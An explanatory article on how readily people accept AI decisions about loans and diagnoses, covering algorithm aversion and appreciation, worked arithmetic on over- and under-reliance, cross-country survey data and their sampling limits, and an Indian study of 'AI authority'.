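# Deference to AI in loan and medical decisions: who accepts automated judgements, why, and with what risks

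## What does it mean to defer to an algorithm, and when is it too much or too little?

Deferring to an algorithm means letting its output settle a question that a person could have settled another way. Algorithms now score loan applications, read medical images and answer questions about symptoms. Many of the resulting decisions, such as loan approvals and diagnoses, are high-stakes, meaning that they have far-reaching consequences for a person's future. People differ a good deal in how readily they accept such decisions, and psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied these differences under a confusing number of names. People can defer too much, as when a patient believes a false all-clear, or too little, as when a patient dismisses a correct warning, and both mistakes can delay treatment.

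### How the systems reach a decision

An automated credit assessment uses a formula built from the lender's records of past borrowers. A statistical procedure finds the weighting of their earnings, debts and earlier repayments that best separates those who repaid from those who later defaulted. The formula turns a new applicant's details into a score, in effect an estimate of the chance of default. Applicants on the right side of a cut-off chosen by the lender get the loan, and the rest are refused or referred to a loan officer for a second look. For applicants without a credit history, some lenders use alternative data, such as phone records or payment messages.

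A diagnostic AI works on the same principle. Its developers take a large set of images that doctors have already labelled with a diagnosis, and adjust a neural network (a formula with a great many adjustable numbers) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The network then gives a probability of disease for each new image, and again somebody has to choose the probability at which the system raises an alarm. A chatbot that answers medical questions produces text instead of a probability, and usually comes with no error rate for the question at hand.

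A formula can still be wrong about an individual. It does well on average for people who resemble the past cases and may do badly for people who don't. In lending, a stricter cut-off reduces the number of loans that won't be repaid but turns away more people who would have repaid. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so wrong refusals are hard to detect. Still, the case for formulas is old and fairly strong. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

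Deference to an algorithm differs with the person's role. Loan applicants and patients are the people the decision is about. They often see only the outcome, which they can accept, contest or respond to by going elsewhere. People who type their symptoms into a chatbot consult the AI for themselves and can ignore its answer. Loan officers and radiologists use the system professionally, see its recommendation alongside other evidence, and sign decisions that mostly affect other people. An applicant's willingness to accept an automated refusal does not show that the loan officer checked it.

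### From authority to AI authority

The sociologist Max Weber described authority as power that people see as legitimate, so that it works without coercion or the threat of violence. A borrower who accepts a loan refusal because no other bank will see her is under the bank's power. The bank has authority over her in Weber's sense only if she also thinks that it, or its formula, had the right to decide.

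In *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig and Nardi (2015) apply Weber's idea to software. They define algorithmic authority as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true. The writer Clay Shirky had already used the phrase for the decision to treat an unsupervised process as authoritative, with Google's ranking of web pages as the example. Lustig and Nardi extended Shirky's concern with what people believe to include what people do, which is what matters for loans and medicine. Elsewhere they define the term as trust in algorithms in place of human authority. Trust differs from legitimacy, because people can accept a system's right to decide while doubting that it decides well, as they do with referees and tax offices.

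They studied Bitcoin, a currency in which software checks every payment against a shared public ledger and no bank or government backs it. They collected 510 survey responses from two online forums and interviewed 22 users. The users preferred the authority of algorithms to that of institutions they distrusted, but they did not obey algorithms blindly. After the exchange MtGox collapsed in 2014 and its customers lost their coins, interviewees complained that it had lacked human oversight. Another time, when a software update split the ledger into two incompatible versions, the operators of the big mining pools, groups that supply the computing power, agreed in an online chat to impose one version. A prominent member of the community wrote that users saw this override as legitimate.

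This study is weak evidence about borrowers or patients, though its concept applies to them better than its findings do. The survey respondents were 96% male and mostly libertarian, and all 22 interviewees were men. They had all chosen Bitcoin, could inspect its code and could leave. An applicant for a bank loan can seldom choose the system, inspect its code or leave.

Research in India, published in 2022, defined AI authority as the legitimized power of AI to influence human actions without adequate evidence of the system's capabilities. The definition adds a condition about evidence but does not require the system to be inaccurate. Someone may accept an excellent system without evidence and come to no harm, so AI authority creates a risk of harm but does not always lead to it.

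### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Acceptance is a stated willingness to let an AI decision stand, and researchers usually measure it with a survey scale. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice or decision. The three do not always move together, so surveys are cheaper than observing behaviour but cannot reliably replace it.

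How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. People can also come to trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice. A researcher can't tell from a person's level of trust whether they would notice a mistake.

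Studies use these terms inconsistently, so the same word can refer to different measurements. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", which is people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks after using it. That is much closer to acceptance, as defined above, than to reliance. The paper also uses "behavioural acceptance" to mean following individual recommendations, which is reliance.

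Ideally, people's reliance on a system is calibrated, meaning it matches how good the system is in the case at hand. Over-acceptance means accepting automated decisions that are wrong, or accepting more of them than the system's accuracy warrants. Under-acceptance means rejecting decisions that are right, or accepting fewer than the accuracy warrants. One part of each definition can apply without the other, as the arithmetic below will show.

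### Aversion and appreciation

Two early findings framed the debate, and they seem to contradict each other. One came from Dietvorst and colleagues, who ran five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done or how many air passengers had left each US state. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in most of the studies were their own. Before choosing, some had seen the model perform, some the human, some both and some neither. The model was more accurate in every study, with human forecasters making 15–29% more error in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, generally even when they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called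 this algorithm aversion, a term that now covers any preference for human judgement over an algorithm that does at least as well.

The data on algorithm aversion don't show a standing dislike of machines. Participants who had not watched the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. Confidence in the model fell after participants saw its mistakes, while confidence in the human fell much less after larger mistakes. Reported confidence was also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Earlier writers had proposed other reasons for aversion, including the belief that an algorithm cannot properly consider the individual. In medicine that worry is called uniqueness neglect, the fear that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case.

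In six experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This held for numerical estimates about an image and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. Logg and colleagues report that these professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm's advice.

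Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants mostly had to choose between a model and themselves, the same arrangement in which appreciation weakened. A person can trust an unknown algorithm more than an unknown adviser and still abandon it sooner after a mistake. Later evidence does not point to one dominant attitude either. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings split about equally, and that after learning something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it while a significant number did not change their choice.

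It is unclear how much of this applies to loans and diagnoses. Little is at stake in forecasting song charts, and a loan applicant never gets to compare fifteen of the scoring formula's forecasts with the true outcomes.

### Counting the two errors

Aversion and appreciation are leanings, and whether a leaning is good or bad depends on how often the algorithm is right. Experimenters therefore count errors. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view, used in 10 of their 22 studies, in which over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The first is measured as the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the second as the share of right advice that they reject. Both rates are needed, because a person can score zero on the first by ignoring all advice, or on the second by following all of it.

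Suppose an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Anyone who rejects its advice gives the opposite answer, which is right whenever the AI is wrong.

Group A follows 95% of all advice, right or wrong. It gets 760 right answers by following right advice and 10 more by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 770. Group B is warier and follows 60% of all advice, so it gets 480 plus 80 right, or 560. Group C follows 95% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, so it gets 760 plus 120 right, or 880. Now suppose that for a subgroup of people the AI is right in only 400 of 1,000 cases, and that each group of users behaves as before.

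| Group | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Right answers when the AI is right in 800 cases | Right answers when the AI is right in 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | 770 | 410 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 560 | 480 |
| C | 5% | 40% | 880 | 740 |

In the ordinary cases, Group A gets 210 more answers right than Group B because it agrees more often with a system that is mostly right, not because its judgement is better. In the subgroup, the same habit leaves it with 70 fewer right answers than Group B.

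The general rule is short. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, f the share of right advice that people follow and g the share of wrong advice that they follow. The share of right answers is then

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − g).

If people cannot tell good advice from bad, they follow both at the same rate, so f equals g and the share of correct decisions becomes (1 − p) + f × (2p − 1), where p is the share of advice that is correct. Following advice more often raises the share of correct decisions when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below, so the acceptance rate alone does not measure safety.

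In the subgroup column, Group C follows 380 pieces of right advice and 240 of wrong advice, which is 62% of all advice, while Group B follows 60%. An observer who recorded only how often people followed the AI would see little difference between the groups, although Group C has 740 right answers and Group B has 480. The AI's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of all cases, an AI that is right in 40% of those cases and about 84% of the others is still right in 80% of cases overall.

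By the case-by-case standard, Group A accepts too much, since it follows 190 of the 200 wrong recommendations. Measured against the system's accuracy, it accepts slightly too little. Following every recommendation would have given it 800 right answers, and it did worse because it rejected 40 correct recommendations and only 10 wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. They separate the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell one kind of case from another. By their definition, a person who knows only the AI's answer, and always follows a system that is right 80% of the time, relies on it to the right degree, because they have no other information to help them spot the 200 errors. Raees and Papangelis are stricter and call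 such behaviour mere compliance, however good the results. Their standard seems better for a doctor, who has other evidence, but rather harsh for a patient.

The sum also gives every mistake the same weight, though in real decisions some mistakes are usually worse than others. A wrong refusal denies an applicant a loan she would have repaid, while a wrong approval can leave her with a debt she can't repay.

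### What real users do

Group C is an ideal. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the example. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One set of participants saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical data, with explanations. The fuller display led people to reject less of the right advice (22.6%, down from 32.2%) but follow more of the wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%), although the evidence for the second change is statistically weaker. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

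The fuller display raised accuracy, so a developer could report it as a success. But participants had only become more likely to follow the AI, not better at telling when it was right, and they would have reached 75% accuracy by following every recommendation. The gain also depended on how often the AI was right. At the same rates, the formula above implies that the fuller display would lower accuracy if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of cases.

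In the car study, participants saw the advice before they had answered, so some who seemed to follow it may have reached the same answer on their own. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) avoided this problem by asking participants for an answer both before and after showing them the advice. Their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, worked with AI advisers that were right in 70% of cases. One task was to predict whether a US defendant would reoffend within two years. With a single adviser, participants' final answers matched the AI's 80% of the time, but most of that agreement existed before they saw the advice. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer only 33% of the time.

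The measure that leaves out such coincidences also shows a trade-off between the two errors. When participants predicted a person's income, they switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one 59% of the time, and kept a right first answer against wrong advice 49% of the time. When they predicted reoffending, the figures were 36% and 73%, so they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to the high stakes of criminal justice. This is plausible, but the participants' answers didn't affect anyone's liberty, and the tasks differ in other ways.

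Figures from different studies therefore need careful interpretation. A rate of over-reliance may be a share of all wrong advice, or only of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix use initial disagreements. The range of participants is also narrow, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review used novices, mostly crowd workers, rather than professionals in the field.

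All these rates apply only to people who can reject the advice. A loan applicant usually cannot, because the bank has already made the decision by the time she hears of it. She may have recourse, a practical way to question, appeal or change the decision. For her, over-acceptance means leaving a wrong refusal unchallenged. If she has no recourse, the outcome is the same whether she accepts the decision or not.

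## How much does acceptance of AI differ between countries, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

Most evidence on how acceptance of AI differs between countries comes from online surveys. The differences are large, and people in India, China and Nigeria generally give more positive answers about AI than people in Finland, Australia or Britain. But some of the gap comes from how researchers phrase their questions and whom they reach.

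### Emerging and advanced economies

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. A panel company supplied just over 1,000 respondents in each country, and in most countries their mix of ages, genders and regions matched official statistics. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to read a short description of generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general, but included no description of AI in loan decisions.

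The researchers measured acceptance by asking "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI", naming the use that the respondent had read about. In emerging economies, 84% of respondents accepted it at least moderately, compared with 65% in advanced economies. The gap in trust was similar, with 57% of people in emerging economies willing to trust AI and 39% in advanced ones.

India ranks near the top for both trust in AI and acceptance of it. Open Magazine's *In AI India Trusts* reports that 76% of the study's Indian respondents were willing to trust AI and 90% accepted it, compared with averages of 46% and 72% across all 47 countries. On the five-point acceptance scale, India averaged 3.8, just behind Nigeria at 3.9. Australia and New Zealand came last with 2.5.

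Acceptance is higher on average in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but the two groups overlap a good deal, so a country's group is a poor guide to its own score. Norway averaged 3.3, the same as Mexico and higher than Poland (3.1) and Hungary (3.0), both of which the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging. Much of the difference between the groups comes from very high scores in Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

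### The Ipsos surveys

The polling company Ipsos surveys attitudes to AI every year. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes a similar divide by region. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to be excited about AI products and to see more benefits than drawbacks in them, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

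One Ipsos question bears directly on loan applicants because it concerns fairness. Ipsos (2026) found that 80% of its Indian respondents trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias. Ipsos' *The British reserve* gives a figure of 38% for Britain. People may be comparing AI with the humans they know. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 54% of people across all the countries surveyed trusted AI not to discriminate, while only 45% trusted other people not to.

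Ipsos appears to describe another Indian figure in two ways, and the milder one, which is easier to believe, is probably not alarming. Its report on India says that 63% fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify the output. Elsewhere Ipsos says that 63% admit they do not always verify AI outputs. This is a much weaker claim, because it covers even somebody who checks nine answers out of ten. The second account adds that 67% use AI tools even when they do not fully trust them. If everyone answered both questions, the stronger wording would mean that at least 30% of respondents contradicted themselves by saying both that they fully trust AI and that they use it without fully trusting it.

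University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI India snapshot* (2025) reports that 81% of Indian workers said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, compared with about two in three employees across all 47 countries. This could include sending a routine AI-written email without reading it, so the figure does not show how Indians would treat an AI diagnosis.

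Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data about AI, presents a similar international picture. However, its cross-country figures on attitudes come largely from the 2025 Ipsos survey, which reached 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and from the Melbourne study, so it is not independent confirmation of their findings. The report also shows how attitudes changed between 2024 and 2025. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2.

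### Afraid and accepting at once

India is also among the most fearful countries in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 Countries and 6 Domains of Application*. The researchers asked 500 people in each country how much they feared the use of AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges, care workers and journalists. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. The table lists these six countries with their average scores from Gillespie and colleagues.

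| Country | Fear of AI in six occupations | Acceptance of AI (out of 5) | Trust in AI (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Among the three highest | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the three highest | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| United States | Among the three highest | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| China | Among the three lowest | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Turkey | Among the three lowest | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Japan | Among the three lowest | 2.8 | 3.5 |

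Low fear of AI in a country does not imply high acceptance, since every combination of the two occurs. Fear and acceptance are both high in India and Saudi Arabia, and both low in Japan. Fear is high and acceptance low in the United States, while the reverse is true in China and Turkey.

The mixture also shows up within single surveys. Nearly 80% of the Indians whom Ipsos interviewed in 2026 were excited about AI and 63% were anxious, so at least two in five were both. The fear study asked about an AI taking on a human occupation, while Gillespie and colleagues asked about the use of AI, which in healthcare meant a tool for doctors. Someone can reasonably welcome software that helps to read scans and dread a court run by a machine. AI judges were the most or second most feared of the six occupations in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

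The fear study tested the theory that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job calls for, such as fairness or warmth. Participants rated how much each occupation needs eight such traits and how far AI could ever display them. The number of traits on which AI was judged to meet the job's needs accounted for about 40% of the variation in average fear across occupations and countries, but for only 0.4% of the variation among individual answers. A pattern that is clear in national averages may therefore be nearly useless for predicting how a particular patient or borrower will feel. The theory also left much of the fear of AI judges unexplained.

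Measures of fear are no more consistent than measures of acceptance. Japan was among the least fearful countries in the study that asked about occupations, yet 70% of Japanese respondents told Gillespie and colleagues that they felt at least moderately worried about AI, and only 37% felt excited. In China 43% were worried, which fits its low fear ranking in the study about occupations.

### Loans, diagnoses and other decisions

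Surveys about particular decisions are rarer. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked two samples of the Swiss public the same questions. The first sample (1,514 people) answered in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second (1,488 people) in July and August 2023. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system" for each of seven decisions. The loan item was "deciding whether a person should get a loan based on their credit history", and the medical items were making a diagnosis and stopping a therapy. The others concerned fake news, insurance premiums, job interviews and the release of prisoners.

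Acceptance depended heavily on the decision. Around 40% of respondents found it entirely acceptable for AI to identify fake news, but only about 3% would accept an AI stopping a patient's therapy without human oversight. Respondents found AI more acceptable for diagnosis than for choosing whom to interview for a job, though diagnosis was among the decisions over which they most wanted human control. They wanted less human control over loan decisions than over diagnosis.

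People in the second sample were less accepting of AI. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who called an AI decision not acceptable at all rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted a human to decide without AI rose from 18% to 26%. For loans, the average answer also moved towards human control, from 2.55 to 2.81 on a scale with AI alone at one end and a human alone at the other. Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount for five of the seven decisions among women, but only for loans among men. Women were also increasingly more sceptical than men of AI in diagnosis and in stopping therapy.

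Baumann and colleagues link the change to the boom in generative AI between the two surveys. The timing fits, and Swiss news coverage of AI grew sharply over the same years, but comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of the boom from that of other events in those 17 months. In both surveys, most respondents favoured some mixture of human and machine. The rise in the number who wanted no AI at all was matched mainly by a fall in support for arrangements in which the AI decides and a human checks.

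Acceptance of AI also fell outside Switzerland. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% in two years, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. In Japan, willingness halved from 43% to 21%, while in India the average fell only from 5.4 to 5.2 out of 7. However, the share of people in the Ipsos surveys who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Greater familiarity with AI evidently doesn't increase acceptance everywhere, and national figures from 2022 are a poor guide to current attitudes.

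### What counts as accepting

The finding that 72% of people accept AI depends on which answers count as acceptance. Gillespie and colleagues counted "moderately", "highly" and "completely", but not "slightly" or "not at all". More than half of the accepting group (39% of all respondents) chose "moderately", so counting only "highly" and "completely" would reduce acceptance to 33%.

The trust question had seven answers, and the middle one, "neither willing nor unwilling", did not count as trust, whereas the middle answer to the acceptance question counted as acceptance. A person who habitually picks the middle of any scale would therefore be counted as accepting AI but not trusting it. Some of the gap between 72% acceptance and 46% trust must come from this, so the two figures are weak evidence that people knowingly accept systems they distrust.

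The Swiss scale also had a neutral midpoint. In the second survey, 32% of answers were on the accepting side of it, or 47% if neutral answers are included. The average Swiss answer works out at about 2.6 out of 5, whereas Swiss respondents in the Melbourne study averaged 3.1. The two scales have different labels, so the exact gap is only a rough guide. But half a point also separates the United States from Argentina in the Melbourne study, which suggests that the choice of question can affect the average about as much as the country does.

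How a survey describes the AI also affects acceptance. Gillespie and colleagues found that healthcare AI was the most trusted of their four uses, with 52% willing to trust it. Baumann and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that medicine is consistently among the areas where people accept AI least. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys described the AI differently. Respondents in the Melbourne study read that healthcare AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease" and that doctors use it to inform their decisions. This wording assumes the benefit and keeps a doctor in charge. The Swiss respondents had to imagine that the AI itself made the diagnosis. Even with the more favourable description, more people in the Melbourne study were willing to share information with healthcare AI (57%) than to rely on its output (48%).

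### Habits of answering

People in different countries tend to answer rating scales in different ways, which psychologists call response styles. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, some prefer the ends of a scale and others prefer the middle. These habits could partly explain why India scores high on fear, trust and acceptance while Japan scored low on all three, since a national habit of choosing high or low numbers would produce this pattern. Ipsos records agreement with statements, so a habit of agreeing would raise its figures for both excitement and nervousness.

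The Melbourne figures allow a rough check on whether a habit of choosing high numbers explains the differences between countries, because respondents rated both the benefits and the risks of AI on five-point scales. The habit raises both ratings, so subtracting the risk rating from the benefit rating removes most of its effect. Indians rated benefits at 4.0 on average and risks at 3.4, a difference of 0.6. In Nigeria, benefits were rated 0.9 higher than risks. Britons also rated risks at 3.4 but benefits at only 3.1, so risks were 0.3 higher. In Australia and Finland, risks were 0.6 higher. The habit therefore cannot account for the contrast between India and Australia.

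However, subtracting risk ratings from benefit ratings in the same way removes some other apparent differences between countries. Colombians rated the benefits of AI at 3.9 and Italians at 3.7, but Colombians also rated the risks higher, so the margin is 0.1 in both countries. Subtraction also does not correct for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, which would exaggerate any margin, whether positive or negative.

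A subtler difficulty is the reference-group effect, which the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues described in 2002. People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so people in different countries judge themselves by different standards. Heine and colleagues noted that experts agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show this. When the researchers changed the group with which participants compared themselves, the expected difference grew.

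Suppose that two people, one in Lagos and one in Helsinki, are equally wary of AI. The first has enthusiastic friends, feels cautious by comparison and answers "slightly", while the second has sceptical friends, feels open-minded and answers "moderately". This effect would, if anything, make the gap between Nigeria and Finland look smaller than it is, so it gives no reason to doubt that the gap is real.

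People may also judge AI against whatever it would replace. A villager with no doctor within reach compares a diagnostic program with no diagnosis at all. Someone who expects officials to take bribes may compare a scoring formula with those officials, which is one reason researchers have looked for a link between acceptance and the state of a country's democracy. Both people could sincerely tell a survey that they accept AI, but their answers would not mean the same thing as that answer from a patient in Zurich who can easily see a doctor.

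### Who answers

The most serious doubts about the surveys concern their samples. In the Melbourne study, 87% of the Indian respondents, 82% of the Egyptians and 78% of the Nigerians had a university degree, far more than in the general population of those countries. Among the Australians, 44% had one. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population as a whole, and 68% of those in the United Arab Emirates were men. University graduates tend to trust and accept AI more than other people do, so having too many of them in a sample raises a country's score.

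Online panels over-represent educated people in rich countries too, though by less. For *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,006 people in eight European countries in June 2021. Of the respondents, 40% had a degree, whereas an estimated 31% of Europeans had any tertiary education, including trade school.

Gillespie and colleagues tested whether the surplus of graduates in their samples could explain their results. The differences between emerging and advanced economies remained after they adjusted for age and education. This is only partly reassuring, because the adjustment assumes that the less educated people in the sample represent less educated people in general. The Indian sample included only about 130 people without a degree. All of them had joined an online survey panel, and they may have little in common with people who seldom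 go online.

If 15% of Indian adults have degrees and those without one are 20 percentage points less likely than graduates to accept AI, acceptance in the whole population would be about 76%, not 90%. That is still well above the 65% average for advanced economies. India's lead over that average would vanish only if the gap between graduates and other Indians were about 35 points, which is possible but large. The lead is therefore probably real, but exaggerated by the sample.

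The Ipsos figures for India come from an even narrower group. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the highest class in the system Indian market researchers use to grade households, and describes them as affluent online consumers. The 80% who trust AI not to discriminate are 80% of this group. For 2025, Apeejay News' *65 Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly* gives Ipsos figures of 65% of Indians excited and 66% nervous. A year later, nearly 80% were excited. Unless Ipsos drew both samples from the same class, the rise may be due as much to a change in who was interviewed as to a change in opinion.

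Data on AI use also suggest that online panels overstate acceptance of AI in emerging economies. In those countries, 80% of respondents reported using AI at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies. But Stanford HAI points out that in data on whole populations, adoption rises strongly with a country's income per head. The panels seem to have recruited the heaviest users in poorer countries. Frequent users also tend to trust AI more, so these respondents are likely to view it more favourably than their country's population as a whole.

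### Which differences hold up

The contrast between the two ends of the ranking is probably real. India and Nigeria score far higher than Australia and Finland in the Melbourne study, and the gap remains after subtracting risks from benefits and after adjusting for education. Ipsos finds a similar divide with different questions. But both organisations rely on people who answer surveys online, so their results could share an error. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between countries next to each other in the ranking mean very little.

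Comparisons within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries, because answering habits and the make-up of the panel affect both sides about equally. The Swiss are far more willing to accept an AI that spots fake news than one that stops a therapy, and this finding is more reliable than any ranking of countries. The same is true of the fall in acceptance between the two Swiss surveys, which used the same questions and weighted both samples to match the population.

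The surveys often provide the least information about the people for whom automated decisions matter most. For example, Indians who apply for a loan without a credit history are unlikely to belong to the most affluent class of household, and many will not have a degree.

Even with a perfect sample, answers to a general question about AI would be a weak guide to views on its use in loans or diagnoses. Respondents can approve of AI in general without having to decide what they would do if it refused them a loan. In Switzerland, the gap between the most and least accepted decisions was wider than the 19-point gap between emerging and advanced economies. The Melbourne study has no question on loans, and its healthcare question is about a tool used by a doctor. Ipsos writes that affluent Indians are highly accepting of AI in healthcare and financial services, but its Indian report gives no percentages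 for either. Surveys of hospital patients come closer to a real diagnosis.

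## What did the study that named "AI authority" find in India?

Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "AI authority" in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, a study in which Indian internet users considered letting AI assess their loan applications and diagnose their illnesses. Most earlier research on how people deal with AI had taken place in communities sceptical of it, and the researchers wanted to study a country where people see AI as something to aspire to. They concluded that AI does have authority in India and warned that this could cause irreversible harm.

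### The interviews and the survey

Kapania and colleagues interviewed 32 people, half of whom had been online for two years or less. The interviews used four imagined scenarios, in which an AI assessed loan applications, gave financial advice, diagnosed illnesses or helped people find a hospital.

Because 32 interviews could uncover people's reasons but not show how common an attitude was, the researchers also surveyed 459 members of an online panel, who rated on a five-point scale how far they would accept AI.

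| What the AI decides | Respondents who accepted it |
|---|---|
| AI decisions in general | 79.2% |
| Whether to approve a loan | 76.2% |
| A medical diagnosis | 72.8% |
| Whom to hire | 72.3% |

These percentages count everyone who chose the midpoint, "moderately accepting", or a higher answer. The average rating was 3.46 for loans and 3.37 for diagnosis, less than half a point above the midpoint. These averages imply that at least 35% of respondents chose an answer above the midpoint for loans, and at least 32% for diagnosis. The true shares could be much higher, but the published percentages do not show whether most people were keen or lukewarm. A sizeable minority, about 125 of the 459 respondents, chose one of the two answers below the midpoint for diagnosis.

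The Indian figures, such as the 73% who accept an AI diagnosis, also look less remarkable beside later ones. The University of Melbourne's survey of 47 countries used the same cut-off and found that 72% of people accepted AI at least moderately. The Indian figures may still be high, because the Melbourne survey asked about the use of AI, which is easier to accept than a decision made by AI.

Respondents' answers depended little on the type of decision. Acceptance of AI in loans, diagnosis and hiring differed by only 4 percentage points, and with 459 respondents each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The Swiss public, by contrast, distinguished sharply between different automated decisions. Perhaps the Indian respondents had a general confidence in AI and applied it to every decision they were asked about. They may also have given similar answers because they were asked a series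 of similar questions, as people often do in online surveys.

### Faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude

From their interviews, Kapania and colleagues identified four attitudes that leave people vulnerable when an AI system goes wrong. The first, which they called faith, is the belief that AI is inherently reliable or even infallible. A patient with this faith would assume a diagnosis was right because an AI had made it, and would see little point in asking a doctor.

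Forgiveness is a willingness to tolerate the system's mistakes. A forgiving user who got a wrong answer from a diagnostic app would blame a temporary fault and use the app again. This is the opposite of the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the two findings are hard to compare because Dietvorst's participants had money at stake, while the Indian interviewees were discussing imagined systems.

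An applicant refused a loan by an AI might blame herself, thinking she filled in the form wrongly, when the formula had assessed her incorrectly. Self-blame also explains how people can keep their faith in AI after bad experiences, since someone who is sure that the AI cannot be wrong has to look elsewhere for the mistake. A borrower who has gone years without access to a bank may be so grateful that an app considered her at all that complaining about its decision seems out of place.

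All four attitudes make people less likely to use whatever recourse they have. An applicant who blames herself for a wrong refusal does not appeal, so the refusal stands. The lender also sees few complaints and many returning users, and wrongly concludes that the system works well. Kapania and colleagues therefore urged developers to reconsider how they measure success.

These attitudes are not always harmful. Forgiving an accurate diagnostic tool for one mistake is sensible, because a person who abandons it will probably do worse without it. Some rejected applicants really have filled in the form wrongly. The problem is that people with these attitudes respond the same way to good and bad systems.

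### Where the authority comes from

Kapania and colleagues traced AI authority to four sources, one of which is people's experience of ineffectual institutions. An AI may seem better to someone who has found banks, hospitals or public offices slow or unfair, even if they know nothing about its accuracy. Researchers elsewhere have tested this explanation more often than the other three, with mixed results.

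Another is the optimistic stories about AI, which are common in India. According to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*, the government think tank NITI Aayog expects AI to add between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion to India's economy by 2035, and the government has launched a national AI programme with a budget of more than 100 billion rupees. A patient can't learn from an economic forecast whether a particular program can read her X-ray, but the forecast may well affect what she expects of it.

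People also generalise from technology that has served them well. Someone whose phone reliably gives directions and transfers money has some reason to trust the next app. But that experience is weak evidence that an AI's diagnosis is right, because a user soon notices when a map is wrong, whereas a patient may not discover for months, if ever, that an AI has missed a disease.

The remaining source of AI authority is a lack of alternatives. It fits the concept less well than the others because people can depend on an app without thinking it has any right to diagnose them. A survey would still count them as accepting AI if they ticked "moderately accepting". Better information about the app's accuracy could correct misplaced faith in it, but it wouldn't give people without alternatives the clinic they need.

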